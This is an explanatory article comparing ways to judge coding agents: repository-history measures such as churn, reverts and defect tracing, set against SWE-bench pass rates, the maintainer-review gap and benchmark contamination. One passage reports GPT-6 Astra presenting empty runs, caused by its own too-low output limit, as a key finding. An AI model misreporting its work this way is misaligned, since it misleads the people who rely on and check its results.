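# Judging coding agents by repository history instead of benchmark pass rates

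## What does a repository's history record?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a software project over several steps and submits the result as a proposed change. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, writes code, runs tests and revises its work. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, contrast agents with earlier AI assistants, which completed lines or blocks of code and needed the user's confirmation at each step. Agents are recent. The company Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, Anthropic brought out Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent followed in May 2025. (GitHub had already used the Copilot name for a completion tool.)

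People usually compare coding agents by pass rate, the share of benchmark tasks whose tests an agent's change passes. A pass rate describes code at the moment of writing, but most software stays in use long after that, while people correct it, extend it and delete parts of it. A repository stores a project's files and a record of every saved change to them, so it holds evidence of what happens to code after it is written. Software engineers were studying these records long before agents existed, and researchers now apply the same methods to agent-written code. The records show in detail what happened to each line but contain much less information about why.

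### The life of one change

In an invented example, Ana and Ben maintain an open-source program that small firms use to write invoices. They want each invoice to show when payment is due. Ana describes the feature in an issue, an entry in the project's to-do list, and assigns the issue to a coding agent.

The project keeps its files in Git, the most common system for recording versions of code, and hosts them on the website GitHub. The agent starts a branch, a separate line of development where it can work without disturbing the version others use. It writes a new function, runs the tests and saves the result in a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole project with an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the previous snapshot. According to Git's glossary, the system "does not store changes, but states". Developers see a change as a diff, which Git computes by comparing two snapshots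 line by line. This matters for measurement because an ordinary diff has no category for an edited line. If someone alters one number, Git counts the old line as removed and the new line as added.

The agent then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code from one branch into another. Its page shows a description, the commits, the results of automatic checks and a diff that reviewers can comment on line by line. Ben asks what happens at the end of February. The agent adds a correction and a test in another commit, and replies. Real requests can run the same way. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a paper on a large public dataset of agents' pull requests, reproduces one in which Copilot's agent took an assigned issue, submitted a patch and answered a reviewer's comment with another commit.

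Ana is satisfied and merges the pull request, which adds its code to the main branch. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to do this. An ordinary merge keeps every commit from the agent's branch. A rebase copies the commits one by one and gives them new identifiers. A squash, which Ana chooses, combines them into one. The main branch gains one 60-line commit, which includes neither Ben's question nor the agent's first attempt. A reader has to look for those on the pull request's page.

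Three weeks later Ben edits one of the 60 lines, because users have asked for a shorter default payment term:

```
-    days = 30
+    days = 14
```

A week later, a user reports that invoices written late in the evening show the wrong date. Ana finds that the function takes today's date from a server in another time zone. She changes the line responsible and commits it with the message "Fix due date near midnight".

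Running `git blame` on the file now shows the commit and author that last modified each line. It traces 58 lines to the squashed commit, one to Ben and one to Ana. According to Git's manual, the output omits deleted or replaced lines, so the agent's `days = 30` is visible only in older snapshots and diffs. Researchers can trace such lines by running the command on an earlier snapshot. For example, running it on the version just before Ana's fix shows which commit the faulty line came from.

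If the new function had crashed the program on the day of the merge, Ana might have reverted it instead. A revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one, and the earlier one stays in the history. The `git revert` command writes a standard message with the words "This reverts" and the identifier of the undone commit, which makes these reverts easy to find. Git's manual strongly recommends adding the reason, but the command works without one. Ana could also have deleted the lines by hand and committed the change with a message of her own, and a search for the standard wording would have missed the change.

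### How agents leave traces

Git records a name for every commit, but it may not be the name of the person or agent that wrote the code. Copilot's agent and Devin use their own bot accounts. Pull requests from Codex, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who set the agent to work (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026). Researchers identify these agents' work by indirect marks, such as a branch name that begins with `codex/` or a note that credits Claude as co-author. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists the marks used for attribution in the AIDev dataset and the number of pull requests from each agent. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how developers set each agent to work and gives the number of its pull requests in the more detailed part of the dataset.

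| Agent | How a developer sets it to work | Typical trace | Pull requests in AIDev | In the detailed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Direct request | Branch prefix `codex/` | 814,522 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Assigned issue | Bot account, branch prefix `copilot/` | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | Direct request, usually in the editor | Branch prefix `cursor/` | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | Slack message or web page | Bot account | 29,744 | 4,827 |
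| Claude Code | Direct request, usually in a terminal | Co-author line in the description | 5,137 | 459 |

Which agents a study finds depends on which traces it searches for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an index of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags that developers add to their author names, and configuration files, which show an agent's presence but don't tie it to particular commits. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for its bot account would have found 3.3% of them. They found 843 commits by Codex, although AIDev contains more than 800,000 of its pull requests. Their explanation is that Codex's work mostly arrives through squashed pull requests, which erase the agent's mark from the commits, whereas Claude Code tends to commit directly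 and sign its commits.

Pull requests and commits also contain different kinds of work. Devin produces both, and Khosravani and Mockus classified them by the same rules. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% and 46%, respectively. The samples came from different repositories, which may explain some of the difference, but it is large enough that a study of pull requests alone should not claim to describe an agent's work in general.

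Traces can also be absent or wrong. Claude Code adds a co-author line to commits and a note to pull requests by default, but users can rewrite or remove both, according to Anthropic's documentation. In spring 2026 Microsoft's code editor VS Code began to credit Copilot as a co-author, and users complained that it did so even for commits made without Copilot, according to heise's *WTF*, a German technology news report. The Linux news site It's FOSS reported the correction. Even a genuine trace shows only that an agent took part in a pull request. When Rahman and colleagues audited a sample from AIDev, they found that a person had made all the substantive changes in 6.2% of the pull requests attributed to agents.

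### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests relies on AIDev, a dataset compiled by Li and colleagues. It contains 932,791 pull requests by the five agents, from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, up to 1 August 2025. Codex accounts for 87% of them, so any average over the whole dataset is close to an average for Codex. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by the same researchers, describes an earlier version that already had about 17 times as many pull requests from Codex as from Devin, the runner-up, although OpenAI had released Codex only that May.

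For most pull requests, AIDev records little more than a title, a description, dates and an outcome. It also includes reviews, comments, diffs and timelines for a curated subset of 33,596 requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity). Codex accounts for 65% of the requests in this subset. Based on labels assigned by a language model, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 new features, 8,106 bug fixes and 3,887 documentation changes in the subset.

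The subset is under 4% of the whole, and it is unusual, since Popescu and colleagues found that most agent pull requests go to repositories with very few stars. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) restricts its data to popular projects to exclude abandoned and single-author repositories, whose code nobody maintains. It acknowledges that its findings therefore do not cover private or legacy code.

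AIDev also has few human pull requests, only 6,618. Rahman and colleagues wanted to compare agent and human code within the same projects, but only 816 of the 116,211 repositories had pull requests of both kinds. They also removed projects that did not look like serious software, pull requests that were never merged, and pull requests that added no source code. This left 1,470 agent pull requests and 1,332 human ones. Copilot accounts for 492 of the agent pull requests, Codex for 491 and Devin for 412. Claude Code has only 31 and Cursor 44, which is too few to support much of a conclusion about either agent.

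AIDev follows a pull request but not the later history of its code, so Rahman and colleagues had to take that history from the repositories, up to the end of 2025. They lost two repositories, one because it was no longer public and one because its owners had rewritten its history. The dataset also covers agents only up to the middle of 2025. A release in May 2026 added human pull requests and task labels, but Khosravani and Mockus note that its coverage of agent pull requests had not changed.

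### From the record to reliability

A repository's history records that someone accepted a change, that someone later modified or removed its lines, and what reasons people wrote down at the time. Neither Git nor GitHub directly records a coding agent's reliability, which is how dependably its merged code does what the people who asked for it intended, without needing correction. An evaluator has to infer reliability from the recorded facts, each of which can mislead.

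Acceptance means that a person or an automatic rule let the change in, not necessarily that anyone examined it closely. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that, in AIDev's curated subset, 24.2% of agent requests received a formal review and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. Ben's question about February was therefore more recorded attention than most requests get. Some checking goes unrecorded, since a developer who uses Codex can read the result before opening the request. GitHub also labels a request "merged" when the same commits reach the main branch by another route, whether or not the request met the project's approval rules.

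A repository's history shows when a line was modified, but the reason for the change is hard to infer. The line `days = 30` did exactly what Ana wanted, and Ben changed it because the project's payment terms had changed. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat a modification as neutral and write that it "does not imply a defect".

A line's survival also does not show that it is correct. Suppose another line in the agent's function fails whenever a firm sets the payment term to zero days, and no firm has done so yet. The line may go unchanged for years and count as some of the most durable code in the project, until a firm sets the term to zero for a customer who pays on delivery.

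Removal is similarly ambiguous. A developer may delete code because it is broken, because nobody wants the feature any more, or because it belongs in another file. `git blame` follows a file when it is renamed, but it follows lines from one file to another only if the user asks it to, so moved code can look as if it was rejected.

Commit messages that give reasons for a change are helpful, but they also need interpretation. Researchers often classify commits by searching their messages for keywords, which can distort comparisons between agents and humans. Rahman and colleagues found that a search for "auth", meant to find security work on authentication, also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add, which creates a false difference between agent and human code. Ana's message is clearer, but it doesn't establish whether the agent made a mistake. If the project had moved to a server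 in another time zone after the merge, the agent's line would have been correct when the agent wrote it.

Software engineers have developed four families of measures from this record. Churn is the amount of code added, changed or deleted over a period, often relative to the size of the code. The revert rate is the share of changes later undone. Bug tracing works back from a commit that fixes a bug to the commit that introduced it, usually with the SZZ family of algorithms. Survival analysis estimates how long merged code stays unmodified, accounting for code still unmodified when the observation ends.

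## What do benchmark pass rates leave out?

All four families of measures need time, because code has to spend weeks or months in a project before its history contains much. A benchmark produces a result as soon as the tests finish. Companies have widely used SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its tasks come from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects, so it draws on the same kind of record as the historical measures, but each task uses the project as it stood at one moment. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, and developers of leading models began to report their scores on it routinely.

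### How a task works

Suppose Ana had fixed the wrong dates in her and Ben's invoice program through a pull request, linked the request to the user's report and added a test. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes how such a request becomes a benchmark task.

The benchmark's builders collect merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they restore the repository to its state just before the merge. The agent gets this old code and the text of the issue, which in Ana's case is the complaint about invoices written late in the evening. It does not get Ana's fix, known as the gold patch, or her new test. It must find the fault, edit the files and submit its change as a patch.

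The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For example, Ana's test might create an invoice at 23:30 and check its date. Pass-to-Pass tests, such as one that checks that an invoice's total includes tax, pass on the old code and should still pass with the patch. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

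Benchmarks have some advantages over repository history. Every agent gets the same tasks from the same starting point, so one agent cannot score higher because people gave it easier work. In the AIDev dataset, by contrast, Codex and Devin worked on different requests for different people. A benchmark also gives its result before anyone depends on the code. Its criterion is clearer than those of the historical measures, and a critic can rerun the tests and dispute them one by one.

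An agent's pass rate depends on both its model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one.

The tasks are also small and rather uniform. The engineers who checked them estimated that 39% would take someone familiar with the project less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. The gold patches for the quickest group change five lines on average. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. New features make up 9% of the benchmark but about 43% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset.

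Finally, the grader runs only the test files that the human developer added or changed. Brand and Denain cite Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' whole test suites and found that some of the models' patches had broken something else.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

A patch can pass the tests and still be code a project doesn't want. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

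The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub in private copies of the repositories. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them where a patch came from, although AI-written code sometimes has a recognisable style. It asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. This instruction favoured the agents.

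For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted every other patch as rejected. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues. For one issue, the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer as much as the code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them years before, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. They seem to have disagreed mostly about finishing touches, since on average they judged these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

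METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The pass rates needed no adjustment, since all the human patches pass the tests.

After adjusting for noise in maintainers' decisions, the models' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that, even with the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

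The baseline is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The reviewers may also have recognised some human patches, because the code is already in their projects. But whether there is a gap doesn't depend on the exact baseline. When METR accepted any patch the maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still about half their pass rates.

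Reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, so a merge depends partly on who reviews the code and when. Merge rates in a real project's history contain the same noise, and nobody reviews those pull requests twice to measure it.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some had poor code quality because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke other code. A third group contained bugs or did not properly fix the issue. This last reason is the most serious for reliability, because these patches passed even though an expert reader could see they were wrong or incomplete.

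The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models. A pass rate would have shown little of this because clean and clumsy repairs count equally toward it.

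METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because METR had to extrapolate from SWE-bench Verified, which has few long tasks.

It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate. METR calls this evidence weak, and five models are too few to be sure.

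Unlike most human contributors, each agent also had only one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments. In the invoice project, METR's procedure would have counted the agent's first draft as rejected and missed the correction that followed Ben's question. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Its reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and the issues were old.

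The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing patches is not a reliable estimate for agents of late 2026. The study's more durable result is that a patch can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, and that how often this happens varies by project and model.

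### Flawed tests and contamination

The month before METR's study, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the answers.

In an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although three experts had approved every task in 2024. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function that the human developer named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so an agent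 that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description left out. For example, one human pull request had fixed three issues, but the task described only one of them.

Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%, because it found about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks to be faulty without examining those that o3 solved reliably. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and its own check of 27 issues found little wrong with that assumption. But if the tests reject good patches as often as OpenAI's audit suggests, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that failed, and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

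OpenAI's second reason is contamination, meaning a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. The 12 projects are public and popular, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

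To see how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for details of the solutions, over 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the human-written fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the relevant change to Django, including the line numbers, when given only a task's identifier.

Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but the errors do not simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a more capable model without that memory would fail. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and many of the remaining tasks were ones that no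 model could be sure of passing without having seen them before.

Repository history avoids part of this problem. A new request in a working project has no published solution that a model could have memorized, and the project's users don't reject a result just because a function has the wrong name.

### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'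 commit histories.

This second audit found many of the same faults. It also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose these lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. For reliability, these tasks are the most worrying, because the benchmark records a success while the bug stays in the code.

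OpenAI attributes the faults to the material the benchmark was built from. People wrote the issues and pull requests for each other, often over long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. They did not intend any of it to evaluate someone who had not seen those discussions.

No single benchmark had clearly taken over by late 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed". In October the group graded three more benchmarks as flawed and one as sound, and could not judge another four for lack of information, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. Evaluators have responded in several ways:

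- Some combine benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes an index based on several software engineering tests, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.
- Others use private code, which models are unlikely to have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from codebases that the firm licensed from companies. The best agent, Claude Code running Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, but there are only ten tasks.
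- Others commission new tasks from specialists. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, worked with 14 partners to write 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

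Epoch AI has also tried something closer to METR's approach, with much newer models. It gave them tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as a failure, because someone would have to reject or revise the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

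The November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. A top benchmark score therefore did not guarantee work that Epoch AI would accept from its own staff.

This is only indirect evidence about coding agents. Most of the tasks are research, writing or design, and one small organisation set the standard. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. No comparable study has had maintainers judge pull requests by the models of late 2026, so the current size of METR's gap is unknown.

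### After the test

Better tests and stricter graders would still assess code only at the time an agent submits it. METR's maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, but no patch entered a project, so nobody had to maintain the code afterward.

Nobody noticed the fault in the invoice function until four weeks after the merge. The function would have passed a benchmark task built from the original feature request, because the tests could cover only the cases Ana and Ben had thought of by then. SWE-bench's tasks also don't change after they are collected, so if a project later finds a bug in one of the human fixes and adds a test for it, the benchmark keeps using the old tests.

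Tests also show little about how hard the code will be to change. Ben could shorten the payment term by editing one line because the agent had put the number of days in a single place. If the agent had written 30 in five places, the function would have passed the same tests, but Ben would have had to find all five. Some newer benchmarks simulate a long series of changes to one project to measure this difficulty, but their designers have to choose those changes in advance.

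Pass rates also leave out who does the repairs. If the agent had fixed the wrong dates itself before any user noticed, its pass rate would have been the same, but Ana would have had less work that week. The project's history at least records who made the repair.

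## Can code churn predict defects in agent-written code?

Churn is the easiest of the four families of measures to compute, because it needs little more than the sizes of the diffs. It measures how much code changes, so it is evidence about reliability only if code that changes more also has more defects. Researchers have found this link in human-written code, strongly in one very large system and less consistently elsewhere. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how accurately defect predictors work on agents' commits.

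### Relative churn in Windows

Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, studied the changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack. The code had about 45 million lines in 96,189 files, compiled into 2,465 binaries. Microsoft recorded defects by binary, so Nagappan and Ball tried to predict each binary's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines.

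They divided raw counts, such as the number of lines changed, by one another to get eight relative measures. In the table below, churned lines are those that developers added or changed, and "lines worked on" also includes deleted lines. Weeks of churn is the total time that developers had files open for editing. The last column gives each measure's rank correlation with defect density, which is 1 if the binaries rank in the same order on both and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

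| Measure | Formula | Correlation with defect density |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Churned lines / total lines | 0.883 |
| M2 | Deleted lines / total lines | 0.798 |
| M3 | Files churned / all files | 0.868 |
| M4 | Number of changes / files churned | 0.288 |
| M5 | Weeks of churn / all files | 0.729 |
| M6 | Lines worked on / weeks of churn | 0.374 |
| M7 | Churned lines / deleted lines | 0.288 |
| M8 | Lines worked on / number of changes | 0.262 |

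The weaker measures mostly serve as cross-checks. For example, M7 is high when developers add much more code than they delete, which suggests they are building a new feature rather than making repairs.

A regression on the raw counts explained 5.2% of the variation in defect density, while one on the eight relative measures explained 81.1%. Nagappan and Ball then fitted the relative model to a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict the defect density of the other 820. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual values, and three more random splits gave similar results. A related model classified binaries as fault-prone or not with 89% accuracy.

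Two invented files from Ana and Ben's invoice program show why the division matters. (The Windows study used binaries, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | `export.py` | `due_date.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines | 2,000 | 200 |
| Churned lines | 100 | 80 |
| Relative churn (M1) | 5% | 40% |
| Defects found later | 4 | 2 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 2 | 10 |

Raw churn ranks `export.py` first, and that file does have more defects in total. Relative churn ranks `due_date.py` first, and that file has more defects per line. If Ana has an hour to reread code, she will find one defect per 100 lines in `due_date.py` and one per 500 in `export.py`.

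Raw churn predicted defect density poorly in Windows because it grows with size. A large binary collects many changed lines even when most of its code is stable, while defect density already divides by size. Relative churn may do better partly because M1, M2 and defect density all divide by total lines, so a small binary can easily score high on all three. But M3 divides changed files by total files and correlates almost as strongly, so the shared denominator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

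The test binaries also came from the same service pack as the ones used to fit the model. The study therefore showed that churn in some parts of a release can predict defects in other parts, but it did not test the model on a later release or another company's software.

Results from other projects are less consistent. Shrikanth and Menzies (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, checked ten common beliefs against the histories of 37 open-source projects. They found strong support for the belief that larger commits are more bug-prone. They found only sporadic support for the belief, shared by 58% of surveyed practitioners, that recently changed files tend to be buggy, and effects could appear in one release and vanish in the next. Menzies (2025), in *Retrospective*, concludes from two decades of such research that the best metrics differ between projects.

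### Scoring each change

The average binary in the Windows study had about 18,000 lines, so a developer warned about one would not know where in it to look. Just-in-time defect prediction instead scores each change when a developer submits it.

To build such a predictor, researchers collect past changes and label the ones that later bug fixes trace back to. They describe each change using only facts available when it was submitted. *ReDef* (2025) lists the usual ones, including churn, how widely the change spreads across the code, earlier defects and the developer's experience. A statistical model learns which combinations tended to precede defects and then scores new changes. The labels are imperfect. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues found in *Issues with SZZ* (2019) that only about half of the commits that the standard method marks as bug fixes really are. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning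 for Defect Prediction* (2017) describes one early large study in which a predictor found 35% of the defect-introducing changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change.

Meta uses a score of this kind in production. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a regression model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe fault that affects users. During holidays and major events, Meta holds back changes that score above a threshold. On past data, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of the severe faults, holding back 10% would have caught 27.9%, and holding back 50% would have caught 84.6%. Holding back 10% at random would catch about 10%, so the score is much better than chance, but most severe faults came from changes outside the riskiest 10%.

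The regression model uses facts about a change but not the code itself. If a file has a bad history, the model can flag a change that only adds comments, even though comments cannot cause a fault. Abreu and colleagues also trained a language model on the text of past changes and their outcomes. It caught about 1.4 times as many severe faults as the regression at the 5% threshold and 1.5 times as many at 10%.

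Meta (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, the score let its engineers release more than 10,000 changes that a normal freeze would have blocked, "with minimal production impact". This is the company's own account, and it describes a benefit in speed rather than in defects found.

Just telling developers about risk has been less successful. For *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a bug prediction algorithm across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior. In a comment that the programmer Boyter (2015) published on a blog, one of the researchers suggested that automated uses, such as choosing which tests to run first, were more promising. Meta's freeze fits that suggestion, because the score determines what happens to a change even if nobody reads the warning.

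### Why agents could upset a predictor

Predicting where defects will appear, however accurately, doesn't measure how many an author caused. Suppose a predictor gives the agent's changes to the invoice program an average risk of 12% and Ben's changes an average of 6%. The agent's average may be higher because Ana sends it the largest tasks in the busiest files. To compare the two as authors, she would have to count the defects that trace back to each of them, as *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) does for agent and human pull requests, and then adjust for the difference in their work.

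A defect predictor might also lose accuracy when agents join a project, because the measures it relies on, such as commit size, would no longer mean the same thing. A 500-line commit from a person may be a week of tangled work, whereas an agent can write 500 lines in a few minutes, many of them tests. There is little data on how much agent and human commits differ in size. Khosravani and Mockus sampled 41 commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, and 58 human commits from the same projects. They found that 34% of the agent's commits and 24% of the human ones added more than 100 lines. Both percentages represent only 14 commits, so the difference could easily be chance.

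*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026, and it links the growth to coding agents. At that rate, a year's total would be about 14 billion. A predictor that has learned to treat ten changes in three months as a sign of a defect-prone file may start flagging files that an agent has merely polished in ten small steps. Developer experience also becomes harder to interpret, because someone who merges Codex's work under their own name gains recorded experience with files they may never have read.

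In *The Ground Is Shifting*, Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) list the link between churn and defects among classic findings that researchers should test again on AI-assisted code. They suggest that churn in such code may reflect insufficient prompting rather than defects. If a developer makes a vague request and then clarifies it, the agent may rewrite a function that had no defect. Squash merges lower measured churn by hiding rewrites made before the merge. Bock and colleagues found that the share of larger public GitHub projects with at least one recognisable squash merge rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025.

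Even before agents existed, predictors lost accuracy as projects evolved, according to 2018 work cited in *KG-Commit* (2026), so teams already have a reason to retrain them. But to test a retrained predictor separately on agents' commits, a team has to know which commits those are. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them written by agents, after removing the agents' signatures. Agents had written only a third of the commits that the most precise detector attributed to them.

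A predictor could instead ignore history and authors. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, that uses only the diff, partly because the company's services change so fast that historical data goes stale. On 2024 data not used to train the model, 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, and it flagged 79% of all the risky changes. A trial during live events had not yet taken place. Such a model would avoid the problems with pace and experience, but agents' diffs may also differ from the human-written ones it was trained on.

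Meta already applies its risk score to AI-written changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that lands low-risk changes automatically. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if its score is in the lowest 5%. The limit for changes from AI tools and bots is the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for certain pre-approved procedures. These limits reflect how much risk Meta accepts from each source. They don't show that the score is equally accurate for human-written and automated changes.

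### Forecasting changes to agents' files

Two studies have tested predictions on agents' work, but neither used defects as the outcome. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses facts available at submission to predict whether a project will accept a pull request and how much review it will need. Rahman and colleagues predicted what happens after the merge, which is closer to predicting defects.

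They took 6,661 files that agents' pull requests had changed in 155 repositories and tried to predict, at the time of the merge, whether a later commit would change each file before the end of 2025. One group of models used the file's tokens, meaning the names and other words in its code. For comparison, they fitted a simple regression using only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months. They tested every model on repositories that were not in its training data.

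The best token models reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70, and the two-fact regression reached 0.78. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen file that someone later modified than to a randomly chosen file that nobody modified. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a larger set of 15,946 files, which also included files changed by human pull requests, the regression scored 0.75 and the token models about 0.69.

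The token model was little help in finding the lines that would change. Rahman and colleagues found that, of the 10% of added lines in each file that the model rated most likely to change, 36.7% later did, compared with 30.1% of lines picked at random and 39.7% of the longest lines.

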